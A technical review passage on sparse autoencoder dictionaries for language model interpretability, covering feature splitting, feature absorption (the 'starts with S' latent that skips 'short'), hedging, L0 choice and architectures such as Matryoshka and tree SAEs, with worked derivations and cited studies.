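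There is a cost if B is ever active while A is off, since A's activation would then have to drop below zero. The remedy is to raise A's activation by a constant amount on every input and let the decoder's offset cancel it. This constant must be $\delta M$, where $M$ is the highest activation B reaches while A is off. The two latents can stay as they are only if the cost is at least as large as the saving:

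$$M \ge m\,(1-\cos\theta).$$

Independent, sparse features meet this condition easily. If B fires on 1% of inputs with strength 1, regardless of A, then $m=0.01$ and $M=1$, while the right-hand side can't exceed 0.02. Dorrell's full condition is stricter, because it applies to all the latents together, but the pairwise version is enough to show why hierarchies are a problem.

Suppose A is a latent for dogs and B is a latent for labradors. Every labrador is a dog, so B never fires while A is off, and $M=0$. The condition then holds only if $\cos\theta=1$, meaning the two directions are identical. At any other angle, moving some of the activation from the dog latent to the labrador latent lowers the loss. So an optimal dictionary can't contain both latents, even if the network represents dogs and labradors along separate directions.

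Splitting into one latent per breed removes the conflict, because the poodle latent can reach its full strength while the labrador latent is off. Such a dictionary is stable under fairly mild conditions. Alternatively, the dictionary can keep a dog latent that fires only on dogs without a latent of their own, which is feature absorption. Dorrell concludes that splitting is probably not evidence that networks lack hierarchies, since this kind of dictionary learning would split them anyway.

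This seems to conflict with the finding by Peng and colleagues that parent latents can return in large dictionaries, probably because the objectives differ. Their proofs assume a limit on how many latents can be active, but no penalty on how strongly each one activates. If the limit is high enough for both the parent and the child to be active, merging them does not reduce the loss.

Dorrell checked the pairwise condition on a dictionary for GPT-2 Small, using the kind of text it was trained on, and found no violations in 14 million pairs of latents (text unlike the training data did produce some). A single input can be enough for a pair to pass, because $M$ is a maximum. If a child latent fires on 0.5% of tokens at a steady strength, one token on which it fires without its parent makes $M$ 200 times as large as $m$. The result therefore rules out strict hierarchies among the latents, but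 hierarchies with a few exceptions could be common.

### One latent per ray

The pairwise condition applies to latents already in the dictionary, but Dorrell also derives a test for whether adding a new one would help. Suppose the dictionary reconstructs some input with an error of length $r$. A new latent that points along this error, with a tiny activation $\epsilon$, lowers the squared error by about $2\epsilon r$ and raises the penalty by $\lambda\epsilon$. Adding it therefore lowers the total loss whenever $r$ is greater than $\lambda/2$.

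An input that activates only one latent can pass this test, because shrinkage leaves an error of exactly $\lambda/2$ along the latent's direction, but an input that activates two latents with different directions always fails. In the example of the two perpendicular features, with $\lambda=0.1$, each activation settles at 0.95. This leaves an error of 0.05 in each direction, with a combined length of about 0.07, which is above the limit of 0.05, so a combined latent would lower the loss. The same is true of every input with two active latents, so the loss stops falling only when no input activates more than one.

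How many latents this takes depends on the number of rays in the data, where a ray is a half-line starting at the decoder's offset. One latent can represent all the points on a ray, because they differ only in their distance from the offset, which the activation can encode. Points very close to the offset need no latent. Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, and only four became active, one for each arm. A quantity that varies along a single line needs at most two latents, however many are available.

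Splitting therefore stops only when every ray in the data has its own latent. If each input contained just one feature, always along the same direction, the rays would be the features and a wide dictionary would find them. But a language model's activation vectors mix many features in varying proportions, so almost every vector lies on its own ray. Splitting would then continue until there was one latent per data point, and the dictionary would copy the data without analyzing it.

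No practical dictionary comes close to this limit, because researchers train on far more vectors than they have latents. A standard encoder might also be unable to pick out a single ray among billions. Dorrell's result shows that the loss favors splitting as dictionaries grow, but not how much of the splitting at ordinary sizes is due to this effect.

### When a split pays for itself

If the loss always rewards more latents, it can't tell a researcher when to stop. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose to choose the dictionary that gives the shortest description of the activations. They imagine sending the activation vectors to a friend who can run the decoder. For each vector, the sender has to state which latents are active and how strongly. If there are $K$ latents, of which $L_0$ are active, and each strength takes $B$ bits, this requires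 at most about

$$L_0\,(B+\log_2 K)$$

bits. Having fewer active latents shortens the message. A larger dictionary lengthens it, because picking one latent out of more takes more bits.

For a GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active and 7 bits per strength, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 numbers in the activation vector directly would take 5,376 bits. A dictionary could instead have a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. Only one latent would be active at a time, but the formula gives about 2,006 bits, nearly all of them used to identify that latent. (The paper prints 13,993, apparently from multiplying the two terms in the bracket instead of adding them.) The 25,000-latent dictionary has the shortest description, although the comparison slightly favors it because its reconstruction explains only 93% of the variance and the other two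 are exact.

Ayonrinde and colleagues apply the same idea to two features that are each either present or absent. Without splitting, there is one latent per feature. With splitting, there are three latents, for the first feature alone, the second alone and both together. The cost of a latent that fires with probability $p$ is its entropy,

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is the average number of bits needed to say whether it fired. If each feature is present on 10% of inputs, the unsplit dictionary needs $2H(0.1)\approx 0.938$ bits per input. The cost of the split dictionary depends on how often the features occur together.

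| Inputs with both features | Average active latents, unsplit | Average active latents, split | Bits, unsplit | Bits, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent features) | 0.200 | 0.190 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 2.5% | 0.200 | 0.175 | 0.938 | 0.937 |
| 5% | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.938 | 0.859 |

Splitting lowers the number of active latents in every row, but it shortens the description only when the features occur together often enough. The break-even point is just under 2.5% of inputs, or a correlation of about 0.16. Judged by description length, a latent for "the" in mathematical prose is worth having only if "the" and mathematics are correlated enough, but the L1 penalty rewards it either way.

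The rule is about ease of description, though. The two dictionaries carry the same information, because anyone who knows which of the three split latents fired also knows which features are present, and vice versa. A code that exploited the dependence between latents would need the same number of bits for both dictionaries. Their description lengths differ because Ayonrinde and colleagues require a separate description of each latent, so that people can understand latents one at a time. Two features could occur together often enough to justify a split and still be separate in the network.

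Description length also favors hierarchies more than sparsity does. Suppose that 10% of inputs mention an animal and half of those mention a bird. Separate latents for birds and for other animals need about 0.573 bits per input. A code that first records whether there is an animal, and records whether it is a bird only if there is, needs 0.569. The saving is tiny, but Ayonrinde and colleagues show that the hierarchical code is always shorter, even though it has more active latents.

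They tried the approach on images of handwritten digits, comparing dictionaries with the same reconstruction error. Narrow dictionaries with many active latents learned latents that looked like small fragments of digits, while very wide, sparse dictionaries learned ones that looked like whole digits from the dataset. A dictionary between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its latents resembled pen strokes that could be reused in several digits. The whole digits are a small-scale version of Dorrell's limit, in which latents become copies of data points.

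### Where the count levels off

Splitting seemed to stop in at least one experiment. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) trained small networks with 64 hidden neurons on three parity tasks. Each task was to say whether the number of ones among four bits was odd or even, so the researchers knew roughly how many meaningful features there could be. They then trained autoencoders with between half and 16 times as many latents as there were neurons, at several penalty weights.

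With a penalty weight of 0.1 or more, the measured number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a weight of 0.01, it kept rising over the whole range of dictionary sizes. Bereska and colleagues attribute this continued rise to the autoencoder cutting single features into spurious pieces. A weight of 10 suppressed the features altogether.

The count that levelled off depends on how evenly activation is spread across latents. Bereska and colleagues take each latent's share of the total activation, compute the entropy of these shares using natural logarithms, and raise $e$ to that power. Four latents with equal shares count as four. If one latent has 97% of the activation and three others have 1% each, they count as about 1.2. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, 21,000 active latents counted as 5,600. A dictionary could therefore keep gaining rare, narrow latents while this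 count hardly changed.

The design of the autoencoders may also have helped, because Bereska and colleagues used the same weights for the encoder and the decoder. The combined-latent arrangement needs different weights for each. Its encoder has to turn off the first latent when the second feature is present, while the first latent's decoder direction stays $\phi_1$. With shared weights and perpendicular features, the first latent responds just as strongly whether or not the second feature is present, so a pair latent can't replace it on only some inputs.

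A stronger penalty can encourage or discourage splitting. It increases how much each combined latent lowers the loss, but it also raises the threshold, $\lambda/2$, that leftover errors must exceed to justify a new latent. The second effect may have dominated in the parity networks, where there was little fine variation to describe. The two-Gaussian test had noise in all 100 dimensions, and splitting kept lowering the loss until the penalty had almost stopped the two-latent dictionary from activating. A penalty weight that prevents splitting in one network therefore may not prevent it in another.

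Splitting alone is therefore poor evidence for or against finer features in the network. Given enough latents and an L1 penalty, an autoencoder would split latents whether or not the network has finer features. A split made under this pressure could still match a distinction the network uses. The base64 latent that turned out to track readable text shows that a split can follow a real difference in the input. The ten or more position latents in GPT-2 Small have no such interpretation so far. Shi and colleagues looked for a study establishing distinct causal roles for them and did not find one.

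## Feature absorption and why sparsity causes it

Nobody knows how many features GPT-2 Small uses for the position of a name, so we can't tell whether ten latents are too many. Spelling is easier to check. A latent for "starts with S", for example, should fire on "short". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) checked hundreds of dictionaries this way, most of them for Google's Gemma-2-2B, and found latents that seem to stand for a letter but don't fire on some words that start with it. They named this feature absorption, because a more specific latent takes over the general one's contribution on those words.

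### The latent that skips "short"

The check requires evidence that the network itself represents the letter. To get it, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on labelled examples to tell from an activation vector whether a token begins with a given letter. The probe's weights form a direction in activation space. The latent whose encoder weights align most closely with the direction for S is the natural candidate for "starts with S".

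The candidate is latent 6510, from a layer 3 dictionary of about 16,000 latents, of which 59 are active on an average input. It has an F1 score of 0.81 out of a possible 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the latent's firings that fall on S words) and recall (the share of S words on which it fires). Anyone reading the latent's examples would probably label it "starts with S". But it does not fire on "short", even though the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085 fires instead, as it does on "SHORT" and other variants of the word.

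Latent 1085 represents the letter S as well as the word "short". Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe direction, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510. But it fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other S words, so it adds about as much of the probe direction to the reconstruction as latent 6510 does on those words.

To find out whether the model uses this component, the researchers gave it a prompt that lists a few words with their first letters, then asks for the first letter of "short". They set one latent at a time to zero, keeping the reconstruction error in place, and measured the model's score for S relative to its average score for the other 25 letters. Zeroing latent 1085 lowered this relative score by more than 6, while zeroing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. The effect disappeared when they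 repeated the test with the probe direction taken out of latent 1085, so that zeroing the latent removed only the rest of it. Latent 1085 therefore matters for spelling "short" because of its S component, not the rest of it.

Absorption is less predictable than an ordinary split. In a layer 0 dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found two latents for the letter L, one for lowercase and one for capitals. Together they cover most instances of the letter, and its case determines which latent to expect. There is no such simple rule for which words latent 6510 skips. Its top examples can't reveal them either, because those are all words it fires on.

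### Why silence lowers the loss

Chanin and colleagues derive the effect from two features. Let $w_1$ be the direction of the parent feature, "starts with S", and $w_2$ the direction of the child feature, "short". Both have length 1 and they are perpendicular. The child never occurs without the parent, so the activation vector is always $0$, $w_1$ or $w_1+w_2$. The dictionary has two latents and no offsets, with encoder weights $u_i$ and decoder directions $d_i$:

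$$u_1 = w_1-\delta w_2,\qquad u_2 = w_2,\qquad d_1 = w_1,\qquad d_2 = w_2+\delta w_1 .$$

The number $\delta$ runs from 0 to 1 and sets how much of the parent's contribution moves into the child's latent. At $\delta=0$, each latent matches one feature.

When only the parent is present, the activations are $z=(1,0)$ whatever the value of $\delta$. When both features are present, they are $z=(1-\delta,\,1)$, and the decoder returns

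$$(1-\delta)\,w_1 + (w_2+\delta w_1) = w_1+w_2 .$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, because the child's latent supplies exactly what the parent's latent leaves out. The L1 penalty does change. If the parent occurs alone with probability $p_1$ and the two occur together with probability $p_{12}$, the sum of the activations is on average

$$p_1 + (2-\delta)\,p_{12} .$$

With $p_1=0.3$ and $p_{12}=0.1$, it falls from 0.5 at $\delta=0$ to 0.4 at $\delta=1$, where the parent's latent is inactive whenever the child is present.

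Part of this reduction in the penalty comes from a longer decoder direction. The length of $d_2$ is $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, whereas decoder directions normally have length 1. Scaling $d_2$ back to length 1 raises the child's activation to $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, so the penalty for an input with both features becomes $1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. The slope of this expression is $-1+\delta/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which is negative for every $\delta$. The penalty therefore still falls as $\delta$ increases until absorption is complete, but by about 12% instead of 20%.

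| $\delta$ | Parent's latent when both features are present | Average penalty, $d_2$ not normalised | Average penalty, $d_2$ of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.450 | 0.462 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.441 |

At $\delta=1$, the child's latent represents both the parent and the child, like the combined latents that make splitting worthwhile. Those combined latents had to be added to the dictionary because either feature could occur without the other. Here the child never occurs without the parent, so the child's own latent can represent the pair. Any dictionary with a latent for "short" can therefore absorb the S in "short" without an extra latent.

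The derivation compares dictionaries within one family, so, as Shi and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that the best possible dictionary absorbs features. Dorrell's condition on pairs of latents fills much of that gap because it rules out having both a parent latent that fires on all its instances and a child latent with a different direction.

Training produces the same result in small cases. Chanin and colleagues generated data from four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and trained a dictionary of four latents. When the features occurred independently, the dictionary recovered all four. When one feature (the child) could occur only with another (the parent), the parent's latent stopped firing when the child was present, and the decoder direction of the child's latent became a mixture of both features. The dictionary still recovered the two independent features perfectly.

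Absorption was only partial when the parent's strength varied slightly. The child's latent could no longer supply the right amount of the parent feature every time, so the parent's latent fired weakly as a correction. With both features at strength 1, the child's latent fired at 1.27 and the parent's at only 0.22. When the parent's strength dropped to 0.75, its latent didn't fire. Absorption was also partial when the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time. The parent's latent then fired at 0.67 when both features were present, compared with 1 when the parent was alone.

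Absorption doesn't require an L1 penalty either. Chanin and colleagues also saw it in a dictionary that instead limits the number of active latents, where turning the parent latent off makes room for another. Partial absorption doesn't improve sparsity here, because the number of active latents drops only when the parent is completely off. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined tokens where a child latent in a TopK dictionary fired without its parent. With 20 latents allowed per token, the parent's value before selection was positive on 85–96% of these tokens, compared with 2–12% for a random latent. The encoder had usually detected the letter, but the parent wasn't selected because 20 other latents had larger values.

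### How often it happens

To measure how often absorption occurs, Chanin and colleagues first collected the main latents for each letter. They added another latent whenever it raised F1 by more than 0.03, so that a split like the one for L wouldn't count as absorption. They then looked for words that the probe classifies correctly even though none of the main latents activate. Such a word counts as absorbed if removing one latent harms the spelling by at least 1 more than removing any other, and that latent has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe direction. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly.

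Mean absorption rates reach about 0.35 and are higher in wider or sparser dictionaries. The derivation makes both trends plausible. A wider dictionary has more latents for single words, each of which can absorb the first-letter feature for its word, and a stricter limit on activity increases the benefit of each absorption. The rates show no obvious pattern across layers. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in dictionaries they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

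Using a similar criterion, Zhang and colleagues measured absorption rates of 22–32% in TopK dictionaries of about 65,000 latents with an L0 of 20 to 40. No TopK dictionary with an L0 of 160 or more exceeded 2.4%. Their ReLU dictionaries never exceeded 7.8%, but a low rate can also mean that a dictionary has no proper latent for the letter. In the sparsest ReLU dictionaries, the main latents fired on only 9–70% of a letter's tokens, and no other latent covered the rest. At a very high L0 of 640, the problem was different, because a letter's main latent fired on at least half the tokens of about nine different letters.

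All these rates depend on thresholds. Chanin and colleagues set theirs by inspecting examples, and report that a fairly wide range would work as well, such as 0.5 to 3 for the required lead. But Shi and colleagues note that there is no estimate of how often the criteria flag a word wrongly. The original metric also misses cases, since it ignores those where the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the letter's contribution. From about layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers, it detects no absorption, though absorption may well continue there. By then, attention heads have moved the information about the letter from the word to the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer, so removing a latent at the word has no effect.

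In *SAEBench*, a widely used set of tests for sparse autoencoders, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) replaced the ablation with a measure of how much of the probe direction each latent contributes. Their version works in every layer and counts partial and shared absorption, but unlike the ablation, it doesn't show that the model uses the information the absorbing latent carries. In the settings they list, any other latent with a positive component along the probe direction can count, however small, so chance overlaps may raise the score. Their version also found that absorption worsened as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, though only slightly in an architecture designed to learn several levels of generality. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, later audited the suite for noise but left absorption out because it diagnoses one particular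 failure, so the audit doesn't estimate how much the absorption score varies between runs.

Most of the evidence also comes from a single task, naming first letters. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the benchmark to families of concepts in GPT-2. Another study of word families measures something different under the same name. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for the merging of several children, such as apple, banana and pear, into one shared direction for fruit. Suppose $k$ children are active at once, each consisting of the parent's direction plus a part of its own with length $\alpha$. With a charge of $\lambda$ per active latent, coding them separately costs $\lambda k$. A single parent latent costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $\alpha^2 k$, so it is at least as cheap when

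$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

They found the predicted ordering in the decoder directions of a small model's dictionaries, using word families from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. But each token in the spelling task is only one word, so $k=1$ and no finite penalty favors the parent. Their result therefore doesn't explain why a latent for S fails to fire on "short", and it can't show whether latents for fruit fail to fire on apples.

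### What a known answer adds

When the base64 latent split into three, both dictionaries could have been accurate, one at a coarser level of detail than the other. That explanation is much less plausible for absorption. If a latent doesn't fire on "short", then "starts with S" is a false description of it, whatever the dictionary's size. A researcher could describe latent 6510 as "starts with S, except for certain words", but the exceptions depend on which words have their own latents, and so partly on the dictionary's size.

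The toy data are stronger evidence, because Chanin and colleagues chose the features themselves. The features were linear and sparse, as sparse autoencoders assume, and there was no superposition, because the four features were perpendicular in a 50-dimensional space. Shi and colleagues observe that a hierarchy and a sparsity penalty are enough to cause absorption. Absorption would therefore remain a problem even in a network that gave every feature its own direction, with no interference.

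The pattern of missed cases is also a problem for using latents as detectors. A latent for deceptive text, for example, could fail to activate on the kinds of deception common enough to have their own latents. Its top examples would still look convincing, and measuring precision alone would not reveal the missed cases.

### Whether the probe is a fair standard

We can show without a probe that latent 6510 fails to fire on a word that starts with S. To claim that the dictionary has absorbed a feature of the network, we must also assume that the network has a "starts with S" feature and that the probe direction marks it. But a probe is an instrument too. The researcher chooses the concept and labels the examples, and training finds a direction that separates them even if the network doesn't represent the concept as a single feature. Chanin accepts that a concept such as "is letter L" might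 be two features, one for the capital and one for the lowercase letter.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested whether the probe creates absorption by measuring absorption without it. They counted a token as absorbed when a latent specific to some of a letter's tokens fired on it and none of the letter's main latents did. Across TopK dictionaries, the share of tokens absorbed had a correlation of 0.975 with the probe-based rate, and 0.993 when they also chose the main latents without the probe, so the probe doesn't create the effect.

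Firing patterns can mislead in other ways. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) describe a latent for words such as "today" and "morning" that also fired weakly wherever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" did. Judged by firing alone, the politics latent would be a child of the time latent. They exposed the mismatch with a probe, but they trained the probe to predict when the politics latent fires, so it would inherit any mistakes in that latent.

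Both ways of measuring absorption still depend on human labels, which the latents don't closely match. For each letter in each of 36 dictionaries, Zhang, Lin and colleagues took the most selective latent that covered most of the letter's tokens. Only 5% of these latents came close to matching their letter. In 55% of cases, the latent fired on nearly all of the letter's tokens, but it fired on 2.7 times as many tokens in total. The extra tokens tended to have the letter a little further in, as "listBox" does for B. They conclude that the learned concept is roughly "the letter near the start". By that standard, a latent for B is right to fire on "listBox", but a latent for S that doesn't fire on "short" is still wrong, because "short" fits both the human label and the broader concept.

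The same latents also missed some words that no other latent covered, such as Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber-". The probe did badly on these words too, which suggests that the network only weakly encodes their first letters. The latents' failure to activate may therefore accurately reflect the network, though it would count as an error if judged by labels alone. Even if the probe's direction isn't a unit of the network, the probe helps distinguish letters that the network barely represents from letters that the dictionary encodes in another latent.

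The network might also have no separate S feature active on "short". It might store the word as one unit whose direction includes an S component, because later layers read the first letter from that direction. Latent 1085 would then be an accurate copy of the unit, and the probe would have found the component that many such units share. Latent 6510 would be a shared latent for S words that have no latent of their own. The ablation can't exclude this, since removing the S component would disrupt the spelling in either case. For Gemma-2-2B, the evidence shows that the obvious name for latent 6510 is wrong and that the reconstruction gets the letter from another latent. It doesn't show that the network represents the letter and the word as separate features, as they are by construction in the toy data.

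## The effects of sparsity level, architecture and training data

Absorption gets worse as a dictionary widens, but narrowing the dictionary causes a different problem. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that when a dictionary has too few latents for all the features, a latent for one feature also takes in part of any other feature that tends to occur with it. This problem, which they call feature hedging, comes from the reconstruction error, whereas absorption comes from the pressure for sparsity.

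### Dictionaries with too few latents

The parent and child features behind absorption can also produce hedging. Let $w_1$ now stand for "dog" and $w_2$ for "labrador", and give the dictionary a single latent, with the same direction in the encoder and the decoder:

$$d=\cos\theta\,w_1+\sin\theta\,w_2 .$$

At $\theta=0$ the latent matches the parent exactly. Without offsets or a sparsity penalty, the average squared error is

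$$p_1\sin^2\theta+p_{12}\,(1-\sin 2\theta),$$

which is lowest where $\tan 2\theta=2p_{12}/p_1$. With $p_1=0.3$ and $p_{12}=0.1$, as before, the best angle is about 17 degrees. The tilted latent reconstructs other dogs slightly worse and labradors a good deal better, and the average error falls from 0.100 to 0.070. The angle is zero only if the child never occurs.

Chanin and colleagues saw the same tilt in training. When the child was present on a fifth of the parent's inputs, its component in the latent was about a quarter the size of the parent's (the formula gives 0.24). A stronger sparsity penalty didn't help, because a latent with a labrador component fires no more often than one without. Hedging also occurred without a hierarchy. When two features tended to occur together, it appeared under a weak penalty and disappeared under a strong one. When they tended not to occur together, the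 latent acquired a negative component of the missing feature, whatever the strength of the penalty.

| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the pressure | Reconstruction error | Sparsity |
| Latents available | One of the two features has no latent | Both features have a latent |
| Effect on the latents | The latent mixes both features, in encoder and decoder alike | The parent's encoder turns off, and the child's decoder takes on the parent's direction |
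| Features affected | Any that are correlated | A parent and its child |
| Effect of a wider dictionary | Less hedging | More absorption |

To look for hedging in language models, they trained a dictionary, added 64 latents and continued training. Once a feature has its own latent, a latent that had been hedging should lose its part of that feature, so its decoder direction should shift along the new latent's direction. They measured this shift and subtracted the shift expected along random directions. In Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much greater in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer than in wider ones, but it was still above zero at 65,536 latents, the widest they tried.

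In one example of this shift, a single latent added to a dictionary of 8,192 came to fire on stylesheet links in web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new direction was one for "rel", the HTML attribute that web pages use mainly for such links.

No single width removes both absorption and hedging. Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption was still rising with width at about 65,000 latents, where a little hedging remains. Features also differ greatly in frequency, so at any realistic width some child features have their own latent and others don't. The same dictionary can therefore show absorption for "labrador" and hedging for a rarer breed.

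### When too few latents can fire

A dictionary can have a latent for every feature and still mix features together if the user allows too few latents to be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested this on artificial data with 50 perpendicular features, of which an average of 11 were present in each input. They used BatchTopK autoencoders, which fix the average number of active latents per input (the L0) but let the number vary between inputs. With 50 latents and an L0 of 11, the dictionary recovered every feature. At an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures but many were still correct, while at an L0 of 5 every latent was a mixture.

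At the same L0 of 5, the wrong dictionary reconstructed the inputs more accurately than the correct one, with a mean squared error of 2.73 versus 4.88. Researchers usually compare autoencoders by plotting error against L0, and such a plot would have led them to reject the correct dictionary.

A small example from their proof shows why. Suppose that one feature occurs alone on 40% of inputs and together with a second on another 40%, both at strength 1, and that only one latent can fire on each input. If each latent matches one feature, the dictionary misses a feature whenever both are present, and the average error is 0.4. Changing the first latent to a 60:40 mixture of the two features lowers the error to about 0.154. The best arrangement has one latent for the first feature and one for the exact pair, which gives no error. This is complete absorption, because the second feature never occurs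 alone in this example.

The mixing appears even when training starts from the correct dictionary, so bad luck in training doesn't explain it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this in a version with five features and a true L0 of 2. When they set the L0 to 1.8, training moved away from the correct dictionary, and the latents for four of the features each gained a component of the fifth, which was correlated with theirs. The component was negative if the correlation was negative. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might then contain some "negative Harry Potter", which need not correspond to anything the network represents.

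They also prove that the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum when some inputs contain more features than the number of latents allowed to fire. The proof leaves out offsets, and without them the pressure is always towards a positive mixture. The negative components probably depend on the decoder's offset, which can add an average amount of a neglected feature to every input's reconstruction. A latent that fires on inputs where this feature is unusually rare can then reduce the error by subtracting some of it.

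Training with an L0 that is too low also causes errors that persist after the L0 is raised. When training began at an L0 of 2 and gradually increased it to 11, many latents stayed wrong. When training began at 20 and decreased it to 11, the dictionary recovered the features.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so they looked for an indirect sign. Mixed latents share components, so their decoder directions overlap more. In the artificial data, the average overlap was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200, and latents were most useful for classifying labelled text at around the same L0. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, they estimated the right L0 to be about 200 to 250. Most of the public dictionaries they checked on Neuronpedia have an L0 below 100. The dictionary whose "starts with S" latent does not activate on "short" has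 an L0 of 59, though it comes from a different layer.

The evidence that many published dictionaries are too sparse is fairly good. Overlap, classification and the low absorption rates that Zhang, Lin and colleagues found at a high L0 all support this conclusion.

The exact value of the best L0 is much less certain. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say overlap is better at ruling out a bad L0 than at finding the best one, since some of the curves are nearly flat over a wide range. The best value also depends on other settings. With only 25 latents for the 50 artificial features, overlap was lowest near an L0 of 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features present at once, and some hedging remained even there. In Gemma-2-2B, overlap was lowest at a higher L0 for JumpReLU autoencoders than for BatchTopK ones. Some latents seemed cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200 and others more mixed,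 so one L0 may not suit every latent.

### What each encoder can separate

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, argue that the architecture limits which concepts an autoencoder can isolate. An encoder first computes a list of numbers $v=W_e x+b_e$. In the simplest cases, it then replaces $v$ with the nearest point in a set $\mathcal{S}$ of permitted codes:

$$z=\arg\min_{s\in\mathcal{S}}\lVert s-v\rVert^2 .$$

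For a ReLU encoder, $\mathcal{S}$ contains every code with no negative entries. For a TopK encoder, the codes must also have at most $k$ nonzero entries. JumpReLU combines a ReLU with a similar projection that determines whether each latent is on or off.

The activation function determines the shape of the region in which a latent fires. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from the rest. A TopK latent fires only when its pre-activation is among the k largest, which gives it a wedge-shaped region and suits concepts that differ in angle. TopK also uses the same number of latents on every input, regardless of how complicated the concept is.

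To test this, Hindupur and colleagues generated clusters of points in a plane, each standing for one concept. A straight line could separate each cluster far from the origin from the rest, but not the clusters nearer to it. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 score of 1 on a far cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on a near one at any sparsity level. A latent that fires on its target and on two other clusters of the same size would score 0.5. TopK latents had moderate scores on both kinds of cluster.

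They then designed SpaDE, an encoder for this kind of data. It measures the distance from the input to a set of learned points and makes the activations add up to 1. Its latents can fire in a closed region around a cluster, and it scored 1 on both. In another test, with clusters of 6 to 126 dimensions, TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's dimension.

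The researchers built these clusters to violate the encoders' assumptions. Each point belonged to only one concept, whereas a language model's activation vector usually combines many. They also tested activations from DINOv2, an image model, and SpaDE had perfect latents for a few of the ten classes, including French horns and petrol pumps. SpaDE also assumes that concepts lie some distance apart, and it sometimes split one cluster in two. A concept's absence from a ReLU dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks it.

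### Training the general latents first

Another approach is to change what the latents have to reconstruct. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and train several nested dictionaries at once, like Russian dolls. If $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone, the main part of the loss is

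$$L=\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\lVert x-\hat{x}_m\rVert^2 .$$

For Gemma-2-2B, the dictionary sizes in $\mathcal{M}$ were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. A latent in the first group affects the errors of all five dictionaries, while a latent in the last group affects only the error of the largest.

This penalizes absorption. Suppose the "starts with S" latent is in the first group and the "short" latent is in the last. If the S latent turns off on "short", the "short" latent can supply the missing component in the full reconstruction, but not in those of the four smaller dictionaries, which don't include it.

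Bussmann and colleagues' dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05 at an L0 of 40, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary. It needed one latent per letter on average, while the ordinary dictionary needed three. Removing its latents for one concept also did less damage to other concepts. But it explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. They conclude that the problems of large dictionaries are "artifacts of myopic training objectives" and not fundamental limits.

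That conclusion looks too strong, because the absorption rate doesn't count hedging. Chanin and colleagues found that the inner dictionaries hedge more because they are narrow. In artificial data with a parent and three children, ordinary training subtracted the children's directions from the parent's encoder, and nested training could add them. The two effects nearly cancelled when the inner dictionary's error had a weight of 0.25. In Gemma-2-2B, making each inner weight about 0.75 times the next one improved several benchmarks over both ordinary and standard nested training. Chanin and colleagues also show that one weight can't always balance every feature.

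### Hierarchies supplied in advance

Other designs specify the relations between individual latents. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) arranges latents in two levels, so that a latent for dogs could have latents for corgis and greyhounds beneath it. In the Tree SAE, Cao and colleagues assign each child latent to a parent and set the child to zero whenever the parent is off. During training, they move children that have stopped firing to parents with more error left to explain. On GPT-2 Small, the Tree SAE's absorption and splitting scores were close to those of nested dictionaries, and its reconstructions were better. However, many of its latents never fire, and some parent-child pairs fail the researchers' test of shared meaning.

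A tree gives each latent only one parent, which Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) consider too restrictive in *When Trees Are Not Enough*. A latent for "the" in physics text, for example, might need two. Their method allows any number of parents, including none, and reassesses them after each round of training. It recovered every set of parents in artificial data with a known structure.

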